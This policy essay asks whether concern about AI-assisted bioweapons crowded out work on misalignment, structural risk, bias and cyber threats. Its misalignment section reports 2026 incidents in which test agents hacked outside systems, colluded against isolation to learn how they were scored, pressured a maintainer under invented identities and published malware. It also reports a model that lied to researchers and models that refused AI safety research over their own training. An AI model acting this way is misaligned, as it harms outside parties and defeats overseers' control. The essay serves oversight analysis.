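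It is easy to see how work on biological weapons could displace work on chemical ones. A company that puts both in one category can fill that category with virology tests and appear to have covered chemical weapons too. Chemists and biologists also compete for places in the same expert exercises, whereas a virologist would rarely be a candidate for a job studying deception.

The evidence that biology crowded out other risks is therefore stronger for chemical weapons than for misalignment, which takes up far more of Anthropic's recent system cards than biology does. For chemical weapons, the evidence is stronger in published tests than in safeguards, because the safeguards that companies adopted in response to biological risks also cover chemical ones. But no company is known to have cancelled a chemical test to make room for a biological one. The gap with biology is larger for explosives,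 but its cause is less clear, because companies might have left such a familiar weapon out of their catastrophic-risk tests anyway.

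## Misalignment under a system built for misuse

Safeguards against biological weapons can also protect against chemical ones, because in both cases a person is trying to get dangerous help from a model. A misaligned model may cause harm without anyone seeking such help. People who worry about misalignment can therefore object to how companies and governments designed their safeguards, as well as to how much effort went into biology.

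### The user as the threat

Most protections against misuse limit what users can get from the model. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add classifiers to catch what the training misses, and check people's identity before giving them a less restricted version. These measures are designed for cases where a user tries to use the model as a tool to do harm. If an AI agent does something harmful during an ordinary task, there is no dangerous request to refuse or suspicious account to close.

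AISI accepted the technical part of this argument in March 2025, when it wrote in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that "misuse safeguards are not designed to resist intentional subversion by misaligned AIs". It wanted more research on control, meaning safety measures that still work if the model tries to get round them. AISI was not objecting to work on biology, and it was hiring for work on both misuse and loss of control.

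Misuse safeguards may also come too late for a misaligned model, which could do damage inside the company developing it before any customer has access. Unless outsiders steal a model, they can misuse it only once its developer gives them access, so many of the safeguards against misuse can wait until release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, models that reached the High level needed safeguards before deployment, and only those that reached Critical also needed them during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covered models that the company had released and, "in some cases", its internal use of models that might get around oversight.

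Tests for misuse can even make it easier for a misaligned model to cause harm. To find out how much a model could help an attacker, testers often switch off its safeguards and give it the tools an attacker would have. This is reasonable if the model does only what its users want, but with a misaligned model it removes protections that might have stopped it.

Filters built to stop misuse can also stop some misaligned behavior. A classifier that blocks hacking can block it whether the idea came from a user or from the model. Anthropic checked this after finding that its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, in which the filters were off. The classifiers it ships with Fable 5 to stop hackers would have blocked all three main incidents. But filters for biological weapons would have been irrelevant to those attacks, and either kind of filter would probably miss a model that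 quietly weakened its successor's safety training.

Filters can also hinder people who are dealing with a misaligned model. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff first tried to defend against them with Anthropic's models. According to Fortune (2026), the models' guardrails blocked much of the work, and Hugging Face switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

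### Karnofsky's example

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments, meant them to apply to more than misuse. He illustrated them with chemical and biological weapons because he wanted "a relatively clear example", free of the commercial and legal concerns that shape companies' own policies. He did not argue that weapons mattered more than misalignment, and he mentioned cyberattack, persuasion and dangerous autonomous action as other risks that commitments could cover. Karnofsky (2024), a follow-up published that December, covered a wider range of capabilities.

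The example is clear partly because it specifies the attacker. Karnofsky imagined someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model would reach the "tripwire", the capability that requires new protections, if it gave such a person a substantial chance of success, which he suggested might mean more than 10%. Having novices try to make and release a real weapon would be the ideal way to measure uplift but too dangerous, so he proposed safer approximations, from laboratory work with harmless substitutes to written questions.

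A similar commitment for misalignment would have to treat the model as the possible attacker. Karnofsky did not write the last column below, which adapts his example.

| | Weapons | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Tripwire | The model could give a novice a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon | The model could get round its developer's monitoring and controls |
| Condition for use | A determined user would reliably fail to get the advice | The model would reliably fail to cause a catastrophe, even if it tried |
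| Condition for storage | Terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights | The model would be very unlikely to copy its weights elsewhere |
| Who plays the attacker in tests | People | A model that deliberately misbehaves |

The condition for storage changes least, but the condition for use is much harder to test. A company can pay people to behave like determined terrorists, but it can't run tests with a misaligned model that doesn't exist yet. AISI's solution is to have testers use substitute models that act misaligned, although a real misaligned model might behave differently.

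Karnofsky also warned that the most important risks might not be those getting attention in 2024, and that many of that year's tests could look ill-conceived within a year or two. His framework could cover misalignment, but someone still has to write the tripwires for it and find ways to test them.

### Which methods transfer

Giving testers access to models before release is also useful for catching misalignment, but the access has to come earlier. If the main danger is that a model will sabotage its developer's own research, testers need access before the developer's staff start relying on it, which may be long before the public release.

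Capability thresholds designed for misuse only partly work for misalignment. They work for abilities that loss of control would require, such as self-replication, and developers can use them to judge when they can no longer safely assume that a model is too weak to cause trouble. But many useful abilities are also dangerous in a misaligned model. A model that programs well can hide a flaw in the code it writes, and a developer won't give up good programming to avoid that. Once a model is capable enough to cause trouble, the developer needs to find out whether it would misbehave, which AISI calls "a significantly harder scientific problem" in *Investigating models for misalignment*.

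Methods for drawing out a model's full ability help to test what a misaligned model could do. UK AISI treats research on these methods as general work that supports all its work on particular risks. In cybersecurity, it has specialists prompt models by hand because automated tests often understate what a model can do. But the same methods can spoil a test of what a model would choose to do. If testers push a model to sabotage a project and it does, they learn little about whether it would have done so without being pushed.

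Stelling and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system poses an acceptable risk. Arguments that a model lacks the ability to cause harm, or that the controls around it would prevent harm, can apply to misuse as well as misalignment. Evidence that a model is unlikely to attempt harm gives little assurance against misuse, because a user can deceive a well-behaved model into helping.

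According to UK AISI's list of posts, the institute was concentrating on loss of control and autonomy when it announced its work on safety cases in August 2024, so safety cases there did not spread from misuse to misalignment. A template that used hacking as its example followed in November, and a worked example for misuse safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) combined capability tests, alignment audits and monitoring data in a structured argument about the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 4. Anthropic judged that the argument also covered Opus 4.1, but not the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so it could not assume that evidence about one model applied to the next.

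Secure test environments, or sandboxes, are also useful for both risks, but biology has contributed little to them. A model that answers written questions about viruses has few opportunities to damage anything, so it needs much weaker containment than an agent that can run programs. AISI released sandboxing tools in August 2025 and, in March 2026, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of sandboxes. The next month, it reported that a sandboxed agent had worked out that AISI was testing it and who one of its human operators was.

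Account checks and trials with novices are both poorly suited to misalignment. Account checks would not have helped in the 2026 incidents, because the people running the agents were authorised users who worked for the developers or for AISI.

A refusal is usually the result that testers want in a weapons test, but it can be a bad sign in an alignment test. In AISI's alignment tests of November 2025, two Anthropic models often refused to help with certain AI safety research, and some of their objections were about their own training. People might need that research to keep AI systems under control.

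### From capability tests to alignment tests

AISI's first published tests measured what models could do and what users could get out of them, and it had to add work on alignment later. Its first technical results, in May 2024, covered models' abilities in cyberattack, chemistry and biology, their skill as agents, and the strength of their safeguards. It published its first alignment results eighteen months later, in November 2025.

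In these tests, AISI found no sabotage by three Anthropic models, including a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5, working as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. Some of their tasks were meant to limit the behaviour or independence of future models, so a model trying to preserve that independence might have sabotaged the work.

A model might behave well only because it recognises a test, so AISI also checked how realistic the simulation was. It reran tasks that its own staff had given to Claude in the simulated company, and the models could not reliably tell the simulated versions from the real ones. But when AISI asked, they could still tell its alignment tests from ordinary work, because the tasks themselves revealed that they were tests. AISI also warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success.

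Souly, Kirk and colleagues published the full study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, in April 2026 and added OpenAI's GPT-5. The same month, AISI reported a second round of tests on newer models, and again none started to sabotage research without prompting. AISI then gave the models the beginning of a sabotage attempt to see whether they would continue it. Claude Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. A test for misuse would not have found this, because nobody in the scenario asked for help with an attack.

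The earlier misuse work helped mainly by leaving AISI with staff who knew how to test agents and a working relationship with Anthropic. The simulation was built on Petri, a free tool Anthropic had made for alignment testing. The difficult problems, such as keeping models from recognising a test, hardly arise with a set of virology questions.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all discovered that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against outside targets. All the incidents happened during cybersecurity tests with some or all of the usual safeguards switched off.

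| Organisation | What happened | How it found out | Outside inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face | A security alert on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers | Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, six days at OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Models gained access to outside systems in four incidents, the earliest known one in January | Searches of past test records in July and August | METR, for eight weeks at first |
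| AISI | Agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs | A security alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began | METR, planned |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was under way. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI's own alert. The best outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were communicating with each other. Many of them had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. Many agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but took part anyway.

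At AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI thinks the agent did so to complete a difficult task, but isn't sure how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario.

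Anthropic searched the records of about 141,000 test runs, found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July. It found the fourth while collecting material for METR. Anthropic first thought the models had simply mistaken the real internet for a simulation. After closer study, it concluded that they had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Mythos 5 was the most worrying, because it published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In a simulation of a similar situation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

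These incidents support the argument that a system built for misuse can overlook risks from the model itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company ran the tests partly to decide what safeguards its models needed before deployment, and had not extended the safeguards on its released models to all its internal tests. In a later experiment, the instructions and software used with the public version of ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it.

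#### GPT-6.1 Astra

Two months later, OpenAI stopped a release because of misalignment. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, and the model promised to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks.

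None of these problems required a malicious user. The decision shows that a company with a large programme of misuse testing can also give up a valuable product over misalignment. It is weaker evidence about how ready OpenAI was before July, because the company had tightened its alignment requirements after the Hugging Face attack.

### Whether the focus on biology left anyone less prepared

OpenAI already had tools for noticing what its agents were doing, which it would probably have lacked if work on biology had left it short of alignment research. Before July, it was monitoring the written reasoning of models in many of its main training runs and in most of its internal use of coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The earlier monitors would probably have done worse,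 because OpenAI has since used the incident to improve them.

The company also missed an early warning. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how important that behavior was. Better rules about whom to tell might have prevented the attack with little effort, and doing less work on biology probably would not have produced those rules.

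AISI's explanation is similar. It had deliberately allowed internet access, which had seemed an acceptable risk with weaker models, and it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was watching the test as it ran, so its security team noticed the unusual data transfers only through general monitoring. AISI now plans to limit internet access more tightly and monitor such tests live.

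Years of concentrating on dangerous users may have made these oversights more likely, since people who regard a model as a tool have less reason to watch it during a test. But that habit came from misuse testing in general, and the tests that went wrong were about hacking. Written biology questions could hardly have led to the same accidents. Blaming biology in particular would require evidence that it shaped the design of the hacking tests, and none of the three organisations has reported any such evidence.

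The work on misuse also helped reveal the problem. The companies trusted AISI as a testing partner, so it could switch off their filters. Its hacking test then produced the clearest example AISI had seen of a model deceiving people in the real world without specific prompting. On 21 July, a week before it discovered the incident, AISI had reported finding cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. Testing what a model can do for an attacker can therefore reveal misalignment, if someone reads the records of how the model did it.

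The inquiries relied less on misuse testing. METR was already testing models for self-replication in 2023, and Redwood specialises in AI control. METR's Frontier Risk Report had also documented dozens of incidents at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without earlier investment in misalignment research, few outsiders could have understood what the agents had done.

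But these experts could examine only what the companies let them see. Wijk and colleagues received more than a thousand full transcripts and took no payment, but they looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents during training were out of scope, so they could not assess why the company had missed the warning signs. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for "demanding these extremely restrictive terms" and suggested that the law should require fuller access after serious incidents. Anthropic has promised METR more access, including records from outside the period of the incidents and interviews in which staff may share confidential information.

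Extra effort on alignment would not necessarily have prevented the incidents either. Anthropic examined its models' alignment extensively before release, and it admits that this work "did not warn us" of misalignment so severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether the targets were real. It has since added such tests but expects other gaps remain. One kind of monitor that Anthropic tried on the old records still missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it treated the model's statement that everything was simulated as true.

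## Structural risk and everyday harms

METR and the companies could investigate the incidents of 2026 because they had particular agents and test runs to examine. Some harms from technology can't be traced to a particular system or event. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to the common practice of sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. They argued that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misuses a system or a system behaves in unintended ways. Policymakers then try to restrain the person or fix the system, and may overlook the incentives and institutions that made the harm likely.

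One of their examples is a fatal crash involving a self-driving Uber car in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. More skilful engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

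Technology can cause harm without an accident or misuse. European railways before the First World War ran on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent but disputed interpretation, this helped start the war and made it larger, although the trains worked as intended. AI might have a similar effect if it helped one nuclear power find another's hidden missile submarines. The threatened country might then feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and a war could begin without any AI system being involved. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought monopolies, job losses and the erosion of privacy could arise in the same indirect way.

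They published this four years before the White House briefing with the test tubes, so concern about AI-assisted bioterrorism can't have caused the neglect they described, though it could have prolonged it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this kind of process could end in catastrophe with no villain and no single failure. The argument runs roughly like this:

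1. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, for example, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI gradually takes over the work, because organisations that use it do better than those that don't.
3. Institutions that no longer depend on people have less reason to serve them, and votes and consumer choices lose much of their force.
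4. Losses in one area lead to losses in others. Those who grow rich from AI can use their wealth to influence politics and culture.
5. Eventually people have so little influence left that they can't win it back.

In this scenario, every AI system could be doing exactly what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues point out that concerns about sudden AI takeover and misuse, such as the creation of bioweapons, have motivated most work on existential risk. This comes close to saying that those concerns crowded out structural risks, but it applies to the fear of AI takeover as much as to the fear of bioterrorism.

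Some of the best-known work on structural risk also comes from people close to catastrophic risk research. David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, had helped plan the research programme of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce. Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when he wrote about structural risk. Interest in sudden catastrophes evidently did not stop these researchers from thinking about slower ones.

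*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because a society whose economy and government were breaking down might not be able to keep building better chips and larger data centres. But this objection applies mainly to the last step, since people could lose a good deal of influence before anything broke down.

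### Why tests and thresholds miss structural risk

AI companies base their safety frameworks on the assumption that danger comes from what a particular model can do. Suppose that AI makes 10% of a country's lending decisions, and that banks hand over another five percentage points each year. After 16 years AI makes 90% of the decisions, and the banks no longer employ enough people who know how to judge a loan. This could happen even if AI models stopped improving in the first year. A developer that tested every release would find the same ability to assess loans each time, so the results would never trigger any action. One cautious developer could do little about this, because the banks could buy a competitor's model.

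Someone could measure the share of lending decisions made by AI and set a threshold. Kulveit and colleagues leave open where thresholds for lost human influence should lie. A developer couldn't enforce such a limit, because only a legislature or a banking regulator could tell all the banks to stop. The FRONTIER Act would not help either, because it covers only large harms from a single incident.

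The focus on bioterrorism may have made this problem somewhat worse. Early studies of biological uplift gave policymakers a model of an AI risk as something with a test, a result and a safeguard, and risks that don't fit that model are harder to get into the rules. But hacking fits it very well, so regulators would probably have adopted the same model even if no one had worried about bioterrorism.

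Many everyday harms are much easier to test for than concentrated power. AISI's early study of career advice found a large difference in how one model treated teenagers from richer and poorer families, and a company could easily set a limit on such differences. The difficulty of testing helps explain why safety frameworks leave out concentrated power, but it doesn't explain why AISI stopped working on bias.

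### What the critics blame

The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the AI industry, published a statement when AISI changed its name in February 2025. Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, objected to AISI's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and took it as a sign that the government was turning to advanced AI for defence. AI Now warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could clear military systems before they were ready. It also wanted evaluations "insulated from industry partnerships".

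The statement criticizes the military use of AI and the influence of companies over the people who test their products. It does not mention biology, bias or jobs. *Mind the Gap*, which Khlaaf had written with two colleagues a few months earlier, did blame the focus on CBRN weapons, but mainly for the neglect of surveillance and military targeting. The two complaints are compatible but call for different remedies, because a government could drop every biological test and still approve unreliable AI for its armed forces.

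Other critics blame the companies' interests. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that company frameworks handle risks well when reducing them also helps the business, since a company that can deploy its models safely can keep building larger ones. According to the post, the frameworks ignore risks "where the labs are part of the problem", such as market concentration, job losses and the capture of public institutions.

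In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) blame the gaps on both commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk that treats the model itself as the source of danger. They also complain that companies' occasional disclosures about risk deal almost exclusively with malicious users and ignore harm from ordinary, profitable uses. That complaint would cover biological misuse, but also fraud and hacking, and their own examples are recruitment scams, malware and political bots.

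### Counting papers and documents

Strauss and colleagues have more evidence than most critics. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading companies and six American universities, and classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, while interest in bias declined until only the universities were paying it much attention.

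This fits badly with the idea that biology was the main cause. Biology supposedly crowded out alignment too, yet alignment research grew at the companies while work on bias shrank. Some of the research on testing may have been about biology, but Strauss and colleagues don't suggest that it replaced work on bias.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for signs of eight neglected subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched. After adjusting for shared authorship, they counted just six company papers on behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, and none of the behavioural papers from either group covered addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them. Universities don't sell chatbots, so commercial interests can't be the whole explanation for the neglect.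 Strauss and colleagues think part of it is that outsiders have too little data on how people use AI products.

Developers in the wider industry still write about bias. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined about 460,000 model descriptions that developers had posted on Hugging Face. Only 2,672 had original text about risks, and most of the others had no risk section or had copied one. Developers who wrote about risks concentrated on technical problems, including bias, while academic researchers wrote more about effects on society.

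Both groups said little about fraud and manipulation, even though malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents in a public database of AI harms. But the database relies on news reports, so it is unlikely to show a gradual loss of human influence.

#### American federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for government. It analysed 684 federal documents about AI, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency guidance, whose last major activity was between January 2020 and January 2026. For each of 24 risks, it counted the documents that mentioned the risk and those that set out detailed measures against it. The table shows eight of the risks.

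| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Competition that encourages unsafe AI | 251 | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 50 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 21 | 1 |
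| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |

More documents mention privacy or surveillance than mention weapons, even though the weapons category also includes cyberattacks. Slightly fewer mention discrimination than weapons, but in each group about 43% of the documents include detailed measures. The economic risks come up much less often than any of these. More than five times as many documents mention weapons or cyberattacks as mention concentrated power.

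Hung and colleagues suggest two reasons why officials avoid the economic risks, neither of which involves biology. People disagree about what a fair distribution would be, and many people would be affected. Privacy and security, by contrast, already have rules that officials can adapt.

The counts have some weaknesses. They combine the years before and after 2023, so they can't show whether any risk received less attention once biology became prominent. They include bills that never passed and leave out general laws, such as those on employment discrimination. An AI model classified the documents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which ran the classification, warns that the model tends to find coverage of a risk wherever a document uses governance language. This may have inflated the figure for competition, the only structural risk in the table with a high count.

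Fraud is an everyday harm that officials often mention without addressing those most exposed to it. A panel of 272 experts rated finance as extremely vulnerable to AI-assisted fraud and scams, but only a fifth of the 160 documents that mention this risk also mention finance.

### What AISI studies now

UK AISI has worked on some of these subjects alongside biology. Its societal resilience programme, new in 2025, set out to track how businesses and the public use AI and what large-scale risks result. Several of the risks AISI planned to model are structural, such as overreliance on AI, economic instability from changes in the labour market, and unstable markets caused by many AI agents interacting.

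AISI prioritizes risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and that the most advanced AI makes particularly serious. Mass unemployment could meet both conditions. A biased program that sorts job applications might not, because it needn't use advanced AI. An institute that prioritized severe risks from advanced AI would therefore tend to exclude work on bias even if it did no work on biology.

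The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) largest published study of social harm is about political persuasion. *How do AI models persuade?* describes three experiments, published in Science in December 2025, with more than 76,000 participants by AISI's count. Participants talked with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers compared their opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

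- Models that the researchers told to emphasise facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models they had simply told to persuade.
- Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point.
- Extra training on successful persuasive conversations made a small, freely available model at least as persuasive as much larger ones.
- The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

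The small model's result supports a complaint in *Mind the Gap* about rules that depend on the computing power used in training. A campaign could use a model far below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations and still persuade people as well as the largest models do. But the study measured the effect of single conversations in an experiment, and AISI doesn't know whether many people would choose to discuss politics with a chatbot for that long.

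The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also begun to study AI's effects on work. Its *AI and the future of work* (2026) describes a pilot study, run with the government's new Future of Work Unit, of how much AI increases people's productivity at common tasks. The study randomly assigned participants to groups, as Active Site did in its biology trial. Productivity data alone isn't enough to predict job losses, since an employer whose staff work faster could either expand the business or dismiss some of them.

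These projects are evidence that an institute with a large biology programme can also study social questions. They are weaker evidence against Khlaaf's worry about company influence because, according to Beaumont, AISI's research on AI and economic activity is part of a partnership with Google DeepMind, which has a commercial interest in the findings.

### Sponsors and opponents

If biology had displaced work on everyday harms, some project on bias or jobs would probably have lost staff or money to a biological one, but no critic seems to have named such a project. What happened to each subject depended much more on who wanted to deal with it.

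Efforts to prevent discrimination by AI had strong support outside the AI institutes. In 2024, Colorado passed a law that requires AI developers to assess and reduce discrimination in areas such as hiring, lending and education. The European Union's AI Act, adopted the same year, sets rules for AI in hiring and credit and bans some kinds of social scoring. Both laws passed while biological weapons were a leading argument for regulating the most advanced models.

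Some officials in Washington opposed efforts to address discrimination by AI. The Commerce Department dropped discrimination from CAISI's tasks in 2025, along with the authentication of AI-generated content. Securiti's *Global AI Regulations Roundup* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law. Officials who had only lost interest in discrimination because they were worried about viruses would have had no reason to join the lawsuit.

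In June 2026 the UK Treasury and science department set up a joint AI Economics Institute to study how AI affects productivity, labour markets, companies and the distribution of income, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026). The institute is separate from AISI, and the government created it without first losing interest in biological risks. Ministers might have created it sooner if they had been less concerned with catastrophes in 2023, but AI's effect on employment was also much harder to measure then.

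Surveillance and military AI are the most plausible examples of risks that the focus on biology crowded out, because time spent on what terrorists might do with AI leaves officials less time for what their own agencies already do with it. More attention to these risks might still have achieved little, because governments use these systems themselves and so have a reason to exempt that use from AI rules.

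The risk of concentrated power has had the weakest support of all, with no established profession comparable to the one behind biosecurity. Competition authorities can deal with monopolies, but no agency is responsible for keeping people in general from losing influence to AI. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* points out that companies are unlikely to write binding rules about their own market power. Institutes that can test models only with the companies' consent are in a poor position to demand such rules.

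## Cyber risk and the test of 2026

Unlike work on concentrated power, cybersecurity has an established profession, large government agencies and laws against hacking. Hacking also became Washington's most urgent AI risk within weeks of Anthropic announcing Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The episode helps test both sides of the dispute. If the focus on biology had crowded out work on hacking, governments should have had few tests for it and been slow to change course. If work on biology had helped work on hacking, the testing institutes should have been ready to assist, and officials should have used them.

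### Cyber testing before Mythos

AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023, and has had to keep making the tests harder. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how AISI began by questioning chatbots, then moved on to capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI later built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. In 2024 the best models could barely manage beginners' exercises, and none completed an expert one before April 2025. By spring 2026 AISI had 95 exercises at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and two security firms had helped build the advanced ones.

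AISI published no blog post mainly about cyberattack in 2025, but it was still measuring AI progress on cyber tasks. It estimated the length of task a model could complete on its own with a given reliability, measured by the time human experts need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. The length would grow almost threefold in a year at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one.

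The American institute had also tested hacking, including in its joint tests with the British in 2024. In September 2025, as CAISI, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Senator Ted Budd (2026) cited the evaluation in a letter to the White House because it had found significant security vulnerabilities in the models. The large AI companies had also included hacking in their safety frameworks or tests from the start.

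Both institutes had tested for hacking risks in every year of their existence, so it is hard to call those risks neglected. Governments might have done even more about them if they had worried less about bioterrorism.

AISI's estimates had pointed to fast progress before Anthropic's announcement pushed the subject to the top of the American agenda. Hilgartner and Bosk's model of public attention would predict this, since an AI system too dangerous to release makes a much better story than a change in a doubling time. Some people thought the story was exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records their point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

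### The response in Washington

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. The company gave the model only to selected partners so that they could repair their systems first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

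CAISI was changing directors at the time. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had told them about the appointment. Transformer also mentions the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term, replaced Burns.

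In the first week of May, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* reports that CAISI had by then completed 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, with a staff of about 30. The total does not show how many evaluations dealt with hacking.

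That same week Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order under which companies would release models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". This was a big change for an administration that had come into office opposing Biden's oversight of AI. Goldman (2026) observed in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that officials now justified testing by immediate threats to national security and talked less about ethics or existential danger.

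The order that followed was much milder. The White House had planned a signing ceremony with technology executives for 21 May, then withdrew the draft at the last minute. That draft would have given the government access to models for 90 days before release, while the final version, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave it up to 30 days.

#### The order and the memorandum

CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reprints the order with comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Trump gave the lead to three bodies: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. They had 60 days to do two things:

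1. create a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model";
2. design a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to such models before release.

The director of the NSA would decide which models were covered. The Treasury would also set up a clearinghouse where companies and critical infrastructure operators would work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The order required only that NIST, CAISI's parent body, be consulted through the commerce secretary, and it did not name CAISI. Daniel Remler of CNAS called it "a mystery" that CAISI was not at least a co-lead, given its experience.

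The order was narrower than Biden's in almost every way.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities it covers | Help with CBRN weapons, cyberattack, evading human control, and other serious risks | Cyberattack |
| What companies must do | Report on training, security and test results | Nothing; access is voluntary |
| Who leads | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
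| Models that a company uses only internally | Covered if above the computing threshold | Not covered |

James Sanders of CNAS noted that the order left out biological risks (first row) and that companies might respond by using more of their models internally instead of releasing them (last row). The second gap matters most for misalignment.

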